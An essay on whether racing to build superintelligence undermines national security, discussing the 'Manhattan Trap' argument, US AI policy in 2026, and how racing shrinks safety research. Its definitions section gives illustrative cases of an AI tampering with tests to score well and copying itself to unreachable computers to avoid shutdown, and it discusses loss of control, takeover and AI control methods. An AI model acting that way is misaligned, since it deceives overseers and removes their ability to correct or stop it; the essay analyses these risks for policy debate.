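# Does Racing to Superintelligence Defeat Its Own Security Aims?

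## The proposals to race and the terms of the debate

Since 2024, some American officials, technologists and company leaders have argued that the United States should build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) before China does. Their main reason is national security, because they expect such a system to give its owner an overwhelming military and economic advantage. Some want the government to organise the effort like the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs in the Second World War.

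Critics reply that the reasons for racing are also reasons to expect the race to end in AI that nobody controls, war, or a concentration of power that ends democracy at home. The best-known version of this argument is "The Manhattan Trap" (December 2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman. If the critics are right, a country that races to become more secure will end up less secure, even if it wins.

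### The terms

Some of the disagreement arises because writers define terms differently. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. A single system that could draft a merger contract, design a chip and plan an army's supply routes, each as well as a good professional, would qualify, but a chess program would not, however well it played. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a stricter definition that requires the system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require only that it cover most cognitive tasks. The choice of definition affects arguments about when AGI will arrive. A few researchers hold that it is already here, which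 is easier to believe on a looser definition.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. A fieldmouse cannot contest a farmer's plan to plough the field because it cannot understand that there is a plan.

Arguments that AGI would lead to superintelligence usually rely on an *intelligence explosion*, very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. If a team of automated researchers takes twelve months to produce its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the one before, the following generations take six months, then three, then six weeks. The whole series, however long, fits inside two years. Real research would run into limits left out of this calculation, such as the time it takes to make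 chips or run experiments. Sceptics add that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Still, Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably already visible in the use of AI coding agents to build AI.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. Suppose developers want software that works, and they train a system by rewarding it whenever its software passes a set of tests. The system may learn to write good software, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. If it learns to tamper, it is misaligned even though its scores are high.

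*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, constrain or stop an AI system. Engineers might order a shutdown and find that the system has already copied itself to computers they cannot reach. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, because engineers who can still switch off a misaligned system may be able to repair it, as they would any faulty product.

Finally, a *decisive advantage* is a lead in power large enough to overcome any rival, including its nuclear deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take their version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 of advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". This is a demanding standard, because a country can have the larger economy and the better army and still not dare to attack a rival that could destroy its cities in return. Rendall and colleagues write that this might change if AI could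 find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or if a missile defence could stop every missile. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them.

### Who wants to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing at length in "Situational Awareness", a set of essays published in June 2024. In the passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take as the essence of the view, he writes that superintelligence will confer a decisive economic and military advantage, that China is still in contention, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He wants the lead partly for safety, because a country far enough ahead could slow down and do the alignment work. His essays have reportedly had influence in Washington.

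Five months later the idea gained some official backing. In its November 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study the security effects of economic relations with China, recommended that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission can only advise. Its wording is unusually direct in making the race part of the programme's purpose, and critics of racing have quoted it ever since.

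The White House followed in July 2025 with an AI Action Plan that had "Winning the Race" in its title. The plan called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. That sentence does not mention AGI, and a country might win a race in AI by selling more of it or using it better, without ever attempting superintelligence. The Commission asked for AGI, while Aschenbrenner wrote about superintelligence. People who expect an intelligence explosion treat these as nearly the same goal, because they think AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence. Someone who doubts the explosion could support the Commission's programme and regard the stakes Aschenbrenner describes as fantasy.

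Company leaders have made similar arguments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has also cited the race in a narrower dispute, warning that some rules on copyrighted material would hurt American prospects against China. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall et al.). These companies would build and profit from the systems, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is a reason to examine each of its steps.

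### The racing argument in four steps

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out the case for it with some care. On their reconstruction it rests on four assumptions:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI, or some other very powerful form of AI, soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who holds that advantage.
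4. Some other actor is racing to AGI, or is likely to race in future.

If all four hold, the argument goes, it is in a nation's own interest to race.

The first of the four assumptions, that superintelligence could arrive soon, makes the argument urgent, since few governments would reorganise their security policy around a technology a century away. Events have strengthened this assumption more than the other three. Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026, and Altman said that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Academic opinion was more cautious. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would be able to outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent. Rendall and colleagues report that expected timelines have shortened quickly since then, and that many people now expect AGI within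 a decade.

The second step is a chain of causes. AGI would automate most or all labour. Large numbers of AGI systems working together would then speed up technological and economic progress and improve the decisions of the society that ran them. A country with a massive lead in technology and wealth could turn that lead into military superiority. Each link may be weaker than the last. A state could double its rate of invention and still wait years for shipyards and factories to catch up, and a rival's spies might copy the crucial software in the meantime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the whole idea of a race depends on this step, because if AGI brings large benefits but no decisive advantage, the loser can catch up in time and has much less to fear from coming second.

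This step also has a condition, which is that the advantage goes to whoever *controls* AGI. The four steps don't rule out a state building AGI first and failing to control it. Many proponents of racing acknowledge this danger. The usual answer, especially from the leading companies, is that developers should solve the alignment problem first and build only aligned systems. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether anyone could do that while racing.

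The third step reflects the fear that an authoritarian state would use its advantage to dominate the world permanently, abolishing free elections and imposing totalitarian control. But a hostile state with a decisive advantage would gravely threaten national security whatever it did with that advantage. Because the step concerns self-interest, the argument applies to the Chinese government as well as the American one. A moral case for an American victory needs a further premise, that the world would be much better off if the United States won, for example because a liberal democracy is less likely to abuse its power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus their criticism on the self-interested version because it assumes less, but they think the same objections defeat the moral version.

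The argument for hurrying depends on step 4, that a rival is trying to build AGI quickly. Without such a rival, the United States could take its time, and step 2 would be a reason to be careful. Proponents usually have China in mind, though whether China is racing to AGI is disputed.

Racers also have three supporting arguments, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include to address the strongest version of the view. The simplest is that aligned AGI would do a great deal of good, such as curing diseases, and that it is better to have these benefits sooner. Another, based on the intelligence explosion, is that once AI can substantially accelerate AI research, both AGI and a decisive advantage may be close, so a short lead at that point could be very valuable.

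The remaining argument is the most interesting because, if it is right, speed reduces safety less than critics suppose. Alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, since findings about weak ones may not carry over to strong ones. Advanced systems might also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align its more powerful successors, but the company disbanded the team responsible in 2024. If alignment research depends on frontier AI, then slowing frontier development also slows safety work, and so improves safety less than it appears to. However, the argument shows only that researchers need access to powerful systems, not that they need a stronger one every few months, before they have understood the last.

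### What a mandate to win is

For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, an actor races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI are driven primarily by the goal of getting there faster than others. A government can therefore want to lead in AI, and spend heavily on it, without racing. A racing actor will avoid slowing its own development, whether through regulation or voluntary restraint, and will try to slow its competitors, unless something else outweighs these priorities. Zuckerberg's sentence about accelerating American innovation and slowing rivals covers both.

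Their definition concerns what drives an actor. A related idea, the *mandate to win*, refers to an instruction from those in charge of a project to reach superintelligence before a rival, with no stopping point tied to safety. An order with a fixed goal, such as building a rocket that can lift ten tonnes into orbit, is complete when the rocket flies, so the engineers can spend an extra year on the valves if the budget allows. Under a mandate to win, the same delay could mean failure however good the valves are, because the project succeeds only if the rival loses.

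In practice, the two approaches differ in how a project responds when a test goes badly. Suppose a national project has a model nearly ready, and its evaluators report that they cannot tell whether the model is aligned. If the project must prove it can control the model before going further, it stops, whereas a director with a mandate to win has to ask how far behind the rival is, and probably does not know.

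Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product, and they take the goal of a race to superintelligence to be a decisive advantage. But even with that goal, the race has no fixed endpoint, because the capability needed to overcome a rival depends on how much the rival has.

### American policy in December 2026

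President Donald Trump describes AI as a race. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he declared in a September 2026 statement that Rendall and colleagues quote. His administration's measures are more mixed. On 2 June he signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in which he credited the American lead partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, but acknowledged that advanced AI raises new national security questions. He also encouraged developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

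On 29 September Trump signed a further order that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI of every kind (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The official American term now covers ordinary chatbots, so an official who uses it does not necessarily mean a system far beyond human ability.

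On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its job is to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Trump's post, quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

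The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the period began on 15 October, when the members adopted their charter at their first official meeting, so the deadline is 12 February 2027. At the same meeting they commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and what they call "model control and accountability". The last is close in meaning to loss of control. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They did warn AI companies not to delay reporting incidents, and Michael is to build the reporting system.

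Michael is an odd choice for it, since *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) places him, with the technology investor David Sacks, among the officials who worry that regulation will slow model development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary reviews of new models. The Commerce Department manages these reviews, and leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have gone through them. Otherwise, the administration relies heavily on companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord that their chief executives signed in September and that Trump has called "morally binding".

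Neither these announcements nor the reporting on them describes a government project to build superintelligence, though a classified one would not appear there. The public instructions to the security agencies point to buying AI rather than inventing it. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump directed them to adopt AI faster and to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Commission's Manhattan Project remains a recommendation, and private companies are building the most advanced American systems with federal encouragement and light supervision.

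It is harder to judge whether those companies work under something like a mandate to win. Kupor told Curi that "we need to win" and that everyone agrees with the President on this. He said the task force's orders were to keep innovation free of bottlenecks and America ahead "while finding a safe path forward". That last clause separates the policy from a pure mandate to win, at least on paper. But in the published interview, Kupor does not describe any test result that would require a developer to stop, or say which aim takes priority if the safe path is slower.

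## The self-defeat argument, premise by premise

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from the racers' own assumptions, rather than by disputing a step in their case, such as how soon superintelligence will arrive. It grants two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. It argues that anyone who believes both should expect a race to risk war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home.

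The self-defeat argument is an internal critique, meaning that it starts from what the other side already accepts. Katzke and Futerman don't argue that superintelligence is near or that it would be decisive. Similarly, if a man wants a guard dog strong enough to overpower any burglar, a friend who has no opinion on whether such a dog is available can still point out that it could also overpower its owner.

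### The two assumptions

Proponents of racing do believe that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects examples, including Aschenbrenner's statement that the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Some opponents of racing agree. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who would rather have the great powers deter each other from building superintelligence, compare a country that alone had it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

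Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could have this effect only if it brought a sudden jump in military capability. An advantage is relative to what a rival has, so steady progress may never produce a decisive one. If AI makes American forces 10 per cent more effective every year, and China follows a year behind, the Americans stay about 10 per cent ahead. That lead would help in a war, but it would not be a reason to start one with a nuclear power. Slow progress would also give the rival time to see what was coming and interfere. The case for racing therefore depends on superintelligence changing the balance of power almost at once, as the atomic bomb did.

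The new AI system must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because even if it won every conventional battle, China could still destroy American cities in retaliation.

A front-runner might also reach the same result slowly, gaining a little each year and putting the gains back into AI until nobody could resist it. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, arguing in a footnote that the losing states would see the result coming and step in, and that gradual advances tend to spread across borders. But the prospect of rivals stepping in is as much a reason to expect a war as to doubt that the front-runner would gain such an advantage.

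Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give more weight to the possibility that gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage. They suggest that if AI systems pass through numbered levels of capability, a system at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 even though no system could overwhelm one just a level below it. A sudden jump would then be only one way to gain a decisive advantage. This matters because part of Katzke and Futerman's case on loss of control depends on the jump.

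The argument assumes that states are well informed, since a government unaware of the importance of superintelligence would have no reason to race for it. It also assumes that they are what international relations scholars call defensive realists, meaning that they act mainly to prevent threats to their survival and do not seek conquest for its own sake. Racers usually describe American motives this way.

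If a state wants only safety from a superintelligent rival, as that description implies, a world in which neither side builds superintelligence serves it about as well as winning would, and at much less risk. A government that wanted supremacy would value winning more. Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the dominance that the United States and its allies enjoyed after the Soviet collapse, and officials in Beijing are unlikely to see that as defensive.

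### How the dangers follow

Together, the two assumptions lead to war. If an American superintelligence would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, and China knows this and cares about its survival, then China has a reason to attack the project before it is complete. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States has nobody to race. The United States might hide its project, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

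Loss of control depends mostly on the decisive advantage. A system able to overwhelm every other military could also overwhelm the state that built it, so a failure would be about as bad as it could be. The sudden jump makes failure more likely, because control methods that worked on weaker systems may not work on much stronger ones, and engineers would have little time to invent others. Competition tempts both sides to move people and computers out of safety research. Of these causes, only competition comes from racing itself. A country with no rivals would also have a dangerous system if its AI improved fast enough, although it could more easily slow down.

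Racing's danger to democracy makes it self-defeating only if the racing government wants to preserve democracy, which is a premise beyond the two that Katzke and Futerman list. The few people in control of a superintelligence would hold a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as well as over China. But a state can survive as a dictatorship, so a government that cared only about survival could accept this. American supporters of racing say they want to protect liberal democracy, so the danger counts against racing for them. It matters much less to the Chinese government, which has no such institutions to lose.

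### Four claims that sound alike

Critics of racing often run together four claims:

1. Racing is dangerous.
2. Racing adds danger that a slower or more cautious policy would avoid.
3. Racing serves the racer's own security worse than restraint would.
4. Racing is bad for all the racers jointly, though each of them does better by racing.

Only the third claim, about the racer's own security, describes self-defeat in the strict sense, where a policy frustrates the purpose for which the state adopted it. Chemotherapy is dangerous and adds dangers that a patient could avoid by staying at home, but it doesn't defeat the purpose of someone who would otherwise die of cancer. The joint claim isn't strict self-defeat either. Fishing crews may empty a lake together, but a crew that stays ashore loses its catch and saves very few fish. A government that sees the arms race this way can sincerely regret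 it and still join in, since it controls only its own choice. Whether the race has that structure is a question for game theory.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows the difference between dangerous and self-defeating racing. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 per cent confident of controlling it. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers that outcome no better than losing control of its own. A state that puts survival first will go ahead, because a 10 per cent risk is smaller than a 20 per cent risk. Racing adds a danger that holding back would avoid, but on these figures it isn't self-defeating.

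Two changes to the sum can reverse the answer. The example leaves out war and the danger to democracy, which Katzke and Futerman elsewhere treat as further barriers that a state must clear in order to win. If the United States has a 90 per cent chance of clearing each of the three, its chance of clearing them all is about 73 per cent, and a 27 per cent risk of failure is worse than the 20 per cent risk of holding back. (This counts every failure as equally bad, which exaggerates the cost of a limited war.)

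The other change is an agreement with China. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 per cent to 5, restraint is better than racing even at the original 10 per cent risk. Katzke and Futerman rely mostly on this possibility, arguing that states which understood the dangers would prefer mutual restraint. But if China were certain to build superintelligence whatever the United States did, the same figures would favour racing. So the strict claim depends on both how a rival would respond and how dangerous the technology is.

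### How likely loss of control has to be

Katzke and Futerman write that they take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they end the same discussion by concluding that a decisive advantage implies a high probability of it. Their reasons support only the weaker claim that the probability is higher with a sudden jump than without one. If the risk were one in a thousand without a jump, and a jump multiplied it by ten, it would still be one in a hundred.

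A defensive state gains little from winning that it could not get from mutual restraint, so if restraint is really available, even a modest risk may be enough to tip the balance against racing. An official who thinks alignment has a 90 per cent chance of working can therefore accept every step of the argument.

The claim that misaligned AI is the most likely outcome is much stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They write that "the default outcome is lethal". If they are right, it hardly matters who gains a decisive advantage, because the winner dies too. A government that believed them would have no security reason to race, even against a rival that was certain to go ahead. Their conclusion requires fewer assumptions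 about China than Katzke and Futerman's does, but far more confidence that alignment will fail.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have moved towards this position. Their scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills everyone. In the other, an American project slows down, solves alignment and leaves a small committee in charge. In their summary, they wrote only that superintelligent systems "might" develop misaligned goals. A commentator at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, thought even this too hopeful and, in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), called the race ending the only realistic one.

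By July 2026 the forecasters were blunter. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, they wrote that they do not expect people to keep effective control if the race continues. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers. He also gave about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe under the verified slowdown he recommends. The two estimates describe slightly different events, but together they supply the comparison that strict self-defeat requires, and the odds are much worse under the race than under restraint. Someone who thinks the estimates are five times too high has to redo the comparison.

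Many researchers are less pessimistic than Kokotajlo. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of a permanent loss of control. A 10 per cent chance is about the risk in Katzke and Futerman's example, in which going ahead was the safer choice until one accounted for the other dangers or an agreement.

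### Denying the decisive advantage

The critique starts from the racers' own assumptions, so a racer can escape it by giving one up. The most obvious one to give up is the decisive advantage, which there are good reasons to doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that catching up with the frontier may be easier than advancing it, partly because a follower can train its own system on the outputs of the leader's. A rival that could not keep up this way might steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

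But a racer who accepts these doubts also gives up the main reason to race. A government that can catch up later has little reason to run a 10 per cent risk of disaster to avoid coming second. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a formal model in which two states choose whether to race or pause. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe the catastrophe that states expect from uncontrolled superintelligence needs to be for pausing to be the better choice.

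Roussel and colleagues get this result by shrinking the advantage while holding the harm from a catastrophe fixed. Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that the two are connected, because an AI too weak to defeat China's armed forces is also less likely to defeat everyone else's if it escapes. A sceptic can therefore say that both the advantage and the danger are smaller than people think. But the connection is weak, because destroying things takes less skill than ruling them. A system could cause enormous harm, for instance by designing a new disease, without being of any use for conquering a nuclear power.

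A country might still have reason to hurry if it wanted a large but not decisive advantage. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the best account of how AI could provide one. It examines how general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer change military strength. Ding and Dafoe found that electricity's effects were broad and slow, and came partly through the growth of industry as a whole. Inventors produced the electric dynamo in 1871, but electricity didn't play a notable part in a major war until after 1914. If AI follows that pattern, a government that spends an extra year on safety tests loses about a fortieth of the time available.

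Katzke and Futerman cite this work as a reason to think that other states could stay roughly level if progress were gradual. That reading is generous, because Ding and Dafoe argue that countries that fall behind don't always catch up. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, before Britain used them, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak for its forces to take full advantage of the technology. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. A lead can therefore last even when progress is gradual.

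But Russia's early success with countermeasures did not give it that lead. Britain led because it had the engineers, factories and power stations to use electricity everywhere. For AI, this is a reason to quickly train engineers, build power stations and get reliable systems into factories and supply depots. A country can do all of this without being the first to reach superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman similarly distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general technological advantage over China, which they took to be the dominant aim in American politics in late 2024.

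A harder, intermediate case is that AI might speed up its own spread by doing the engineering that took people decades with electricity. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely unless countries agree to slow down. At that pace, a one-year lead would be worth ten years of progress at the old rate. An army ten years ahead has a great advantage in a conventional war, even if its enemy's nuclear missiles still work.

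This gives a state a reason to hurry. It also weakens the argument about war, since a rival whose deterrent survives has less cause to risk a first strike. But it does little to weaken the argument about control, because progress that fast would leave engineers almost as little time to test each system as a sudden jump would.

Other critics think that even the milder motive backfires. Vice President J.D. Vance said in Paris that in a world of weaponised AI, only American leadership could protect American AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries that drop regulation to gain such leadership instead give their adversaries new vulnerabilities to exploit. For example, an electricity company that rushes an untested AI system into its control room may give foreign hackers a way in. This version of the self-defeat argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, but it does need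 evidence that the new weaknesses outweigh the benefits of adopting AI sooner, and that balance will vary by use.

An advocate of racing can also accept that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage but reject part of the assumption about states. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. A Chinese company might then pursue it for profit while nobody in the Chinese government thought an American data centre was worth starting a war over. Katzke and Futerman leave out this case because they treat a rival as either alert to the whole danger or unaware of it.

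The gap is real, but relying on it would be unwise. Officials who don't believe in superintelligence are also unlikely to guard against losing control of it. They could also change their minds quickly. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival could see that American systems were going through an intelligence explosion.

### What later versions change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum name five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Three resemble Katzke and Futerman's dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of an aligned system by whoever controls it, and a preventive war. The other two are a cascade of smaller disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems by people who each have good reasons to rely on them. Technical alignment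 by itself removes only the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. Laws and treaties would have to deal with much of the rest, and a race leaves less time to write them.

After granting the racers' assumptions to show how dangerous a race would be, they also dispute one of those assumptions, the decisive advantage. This creates a small inconsistency. They attribute the risk of misuse to AGI letting its owner dominate the world, so that risk should shrink if such power is doubtful, but they lower only the value of winning. The other additions hold up better, because neither a cascade of disruptions nor a gradual transfer of power requires anyone to have a decisive advantage. A racer who rejects the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* by denying that advantage would still have to answer these additions.

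Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are careful about the strict claim of self-defeat. They argue that racing is generally against a state's own interest, partly because it makes the rival more likely to race. But they take no stand on what a state should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless, a situation they consider unrealistic.

Rendall and colleagues keep two of the three dangers, war and loss of control. They replace the third, the threat to democracy, with the possibility that the United States might lose the race, and mention democracy only in a passing remark about American dictators. They also leave open whether superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. They suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

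The risk of losing makes an American race self-defeating only if the race would draw in a competitor who would otherwise have stayed out. If China were already racing, American restraint could make a Chinese victory more likely. Rendall and colleagues think an American race might draw China in. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

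## How a mandate to win raises the risk of misaligned AI

Every version of the self-defeat argument attributes part of the danger of losing control to racing. That claim needs a mechanism, because rushed work doesn't always fail. Plenty of wartime projects, for example, produced equipment that worked. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, has a simple model that helps show where haste would increase the danger.

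### Carlsmith's model

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, treats the power of AI systems as a single scale. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. Development is safe while the frontier stays inside the range. For example, if a developer can safely handle systems up to level 6, building a level 7 system is unsafe even if, by luck, nothing goes wrong.

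Three things keep the most advanced AI within the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely. *Safety progress* extends that range, for example through better ways to shape an AI's goals or limit what it can do. *Risk evaluation* means finding out where the range ends and where the next system will fall. *Capability restraint* is the ability to stop, slow or steer development when it looks unsafe. Carlsmith compares the developer to explorers in a dark cave, where slime on the walls gives off poison gas when touched. They can melt the slime with a lamp, look for it with a weak torch, or stand still until the way is clear. A race puts pressure on the developer to move forward before it is safe.

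Carlsmith calls this a toy model and lists what it omits. Capability isn't one scale, because a system can be very good at chemistry and poor at planning. Safety is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide what chance of failure is acceptable. A developer that could build a system safely may still build it carelessly. This last omission matters here because a mandate to win could make a developer careless enough to cause an accident well inside the safety range.

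### Less time and fewer people

The most direct effect of racing is to leave less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a case in which racing doubles the speed of AI development. Developers then replace each system twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it for safety work, and they have done less safety research by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

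To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a project with 200 safety researchers is four model generations away from a system that would be catastrophic if misaligned. Each generation lasts twelve months without a race, but a race shortens that to six.

| Illustrative case | Months per generation | Safety researchers | Researcher-years per generation | Researcher-years before the dangerous system |
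|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 12 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Race, same staff | 6 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Race, half the staff moved to capability work | 6 | 100 | 50 | 200 |

Halving the time halves the safety work, and moving half the staff halves it again, to a quarter of the original. The last row presumably understates the loss, since the hundred people who changed jobs would shorten the generations further. Safety work also competes for computing power, so an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a month has to wait if those chips are training the next model.

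A rich government could avoid the loss in the second row by hiring another 200 safety researchers. It could do this while still moving fast, but a mandate to win makes it unlikely, because those researchers and the chips they used could instead help win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to pull most human and AI labour into improving capabilities and fending off rivals. Some safety work also can't be sped up with more money. Studying whether a system's behaviour drifts over six months of use takes six months, however many researchers there are.

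Still, doing a quarter of the work need not quadruple the risk, because the effect depends on how much work alignment needs, which nobody knows. If 150 researcher-years would be enough, even the worst case in the table provides enough. If alignment takes 5,000, the project fails in all three cases, and only a much longer delay would help. The race changes the outcome only if the requirement lies between 200 and 800. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can therefore accept these calculations without concluding that the race raises the risk.

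Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it is unwise to bet on the low figure when the true one is unknown. Carlsmith complains that many approaches to alignment seem to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die".

### Tests that nobody can act on

Racing also makes the remaining safety work less useful. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a project's next model is dangerous, and a test detects three in four dangerous models. If a bad result stops the release, the chance of releasing a dangerous model falls to 5 per cent. But if the director releases the model regardless of the result, to stay ahead, the chance remains 20 per cent.

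Much safety research is of this kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list tests for dangerous abilities such as deception, forecasts of AI progress, and audits that look for hidden objectives. They also list *AI control*, a set of methods for getting useful work safely from a system that may be misaligned. Most AI control researchers admit that these methods work only up to a certain level of capability, so somebody must be able to keep systems below that level. A race undermines much of the technical research that its supporters often rely on to make it safe.

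Even in a race, a bad test result can be useful. It may lead engineers to a fault they can repair in a fortnight, or convince a sceptical official that the danger is real. But if a proper repair would take a year, the project will probably settle for a quick patch, which may stop the bad behaviour during tests without removing its cause.

### Secrecy and the burden of proof

Secrecy reduces the number of people who might find the fault. Racers have good reason to hide their research from competitors, and Rendall and colleagues note that this makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Secrecy also deprives each project of outside technical help. In Carlsmith's model, a developer's safety range depends partly on published research and shared testing methods, so two secret projects might each solve half of the alignment problem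 without learning that the other had solved the rest.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a paper on how to control a powerful system may also help a rival build one. A secret project could admit reviewers with security clearances, but they would report to the people rushing the project and could not take their concerns to anyone else.

Even an honest review will often be inconclusive, because the science of testing AI is young. When the evidence is unclear, an aircraft maker must keep its new airliner on the ground, but under a mandate to win, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop.

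In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith argues that developers should have to produce safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party has certified them. A race creates pressure to accept more risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

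Carlsmith does not want developers to wait for certainty, because delay is harmful too. Other disasters could strike in the meantime, and people will die whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. He roughly estimates the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent, and the average person's annual risk of death at about 0.75 per cent. On those figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades. His argument supports a slower pace that responds to evidence, but not a demand for formal proof of safety, which might never come.

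### Faster and riskier designs

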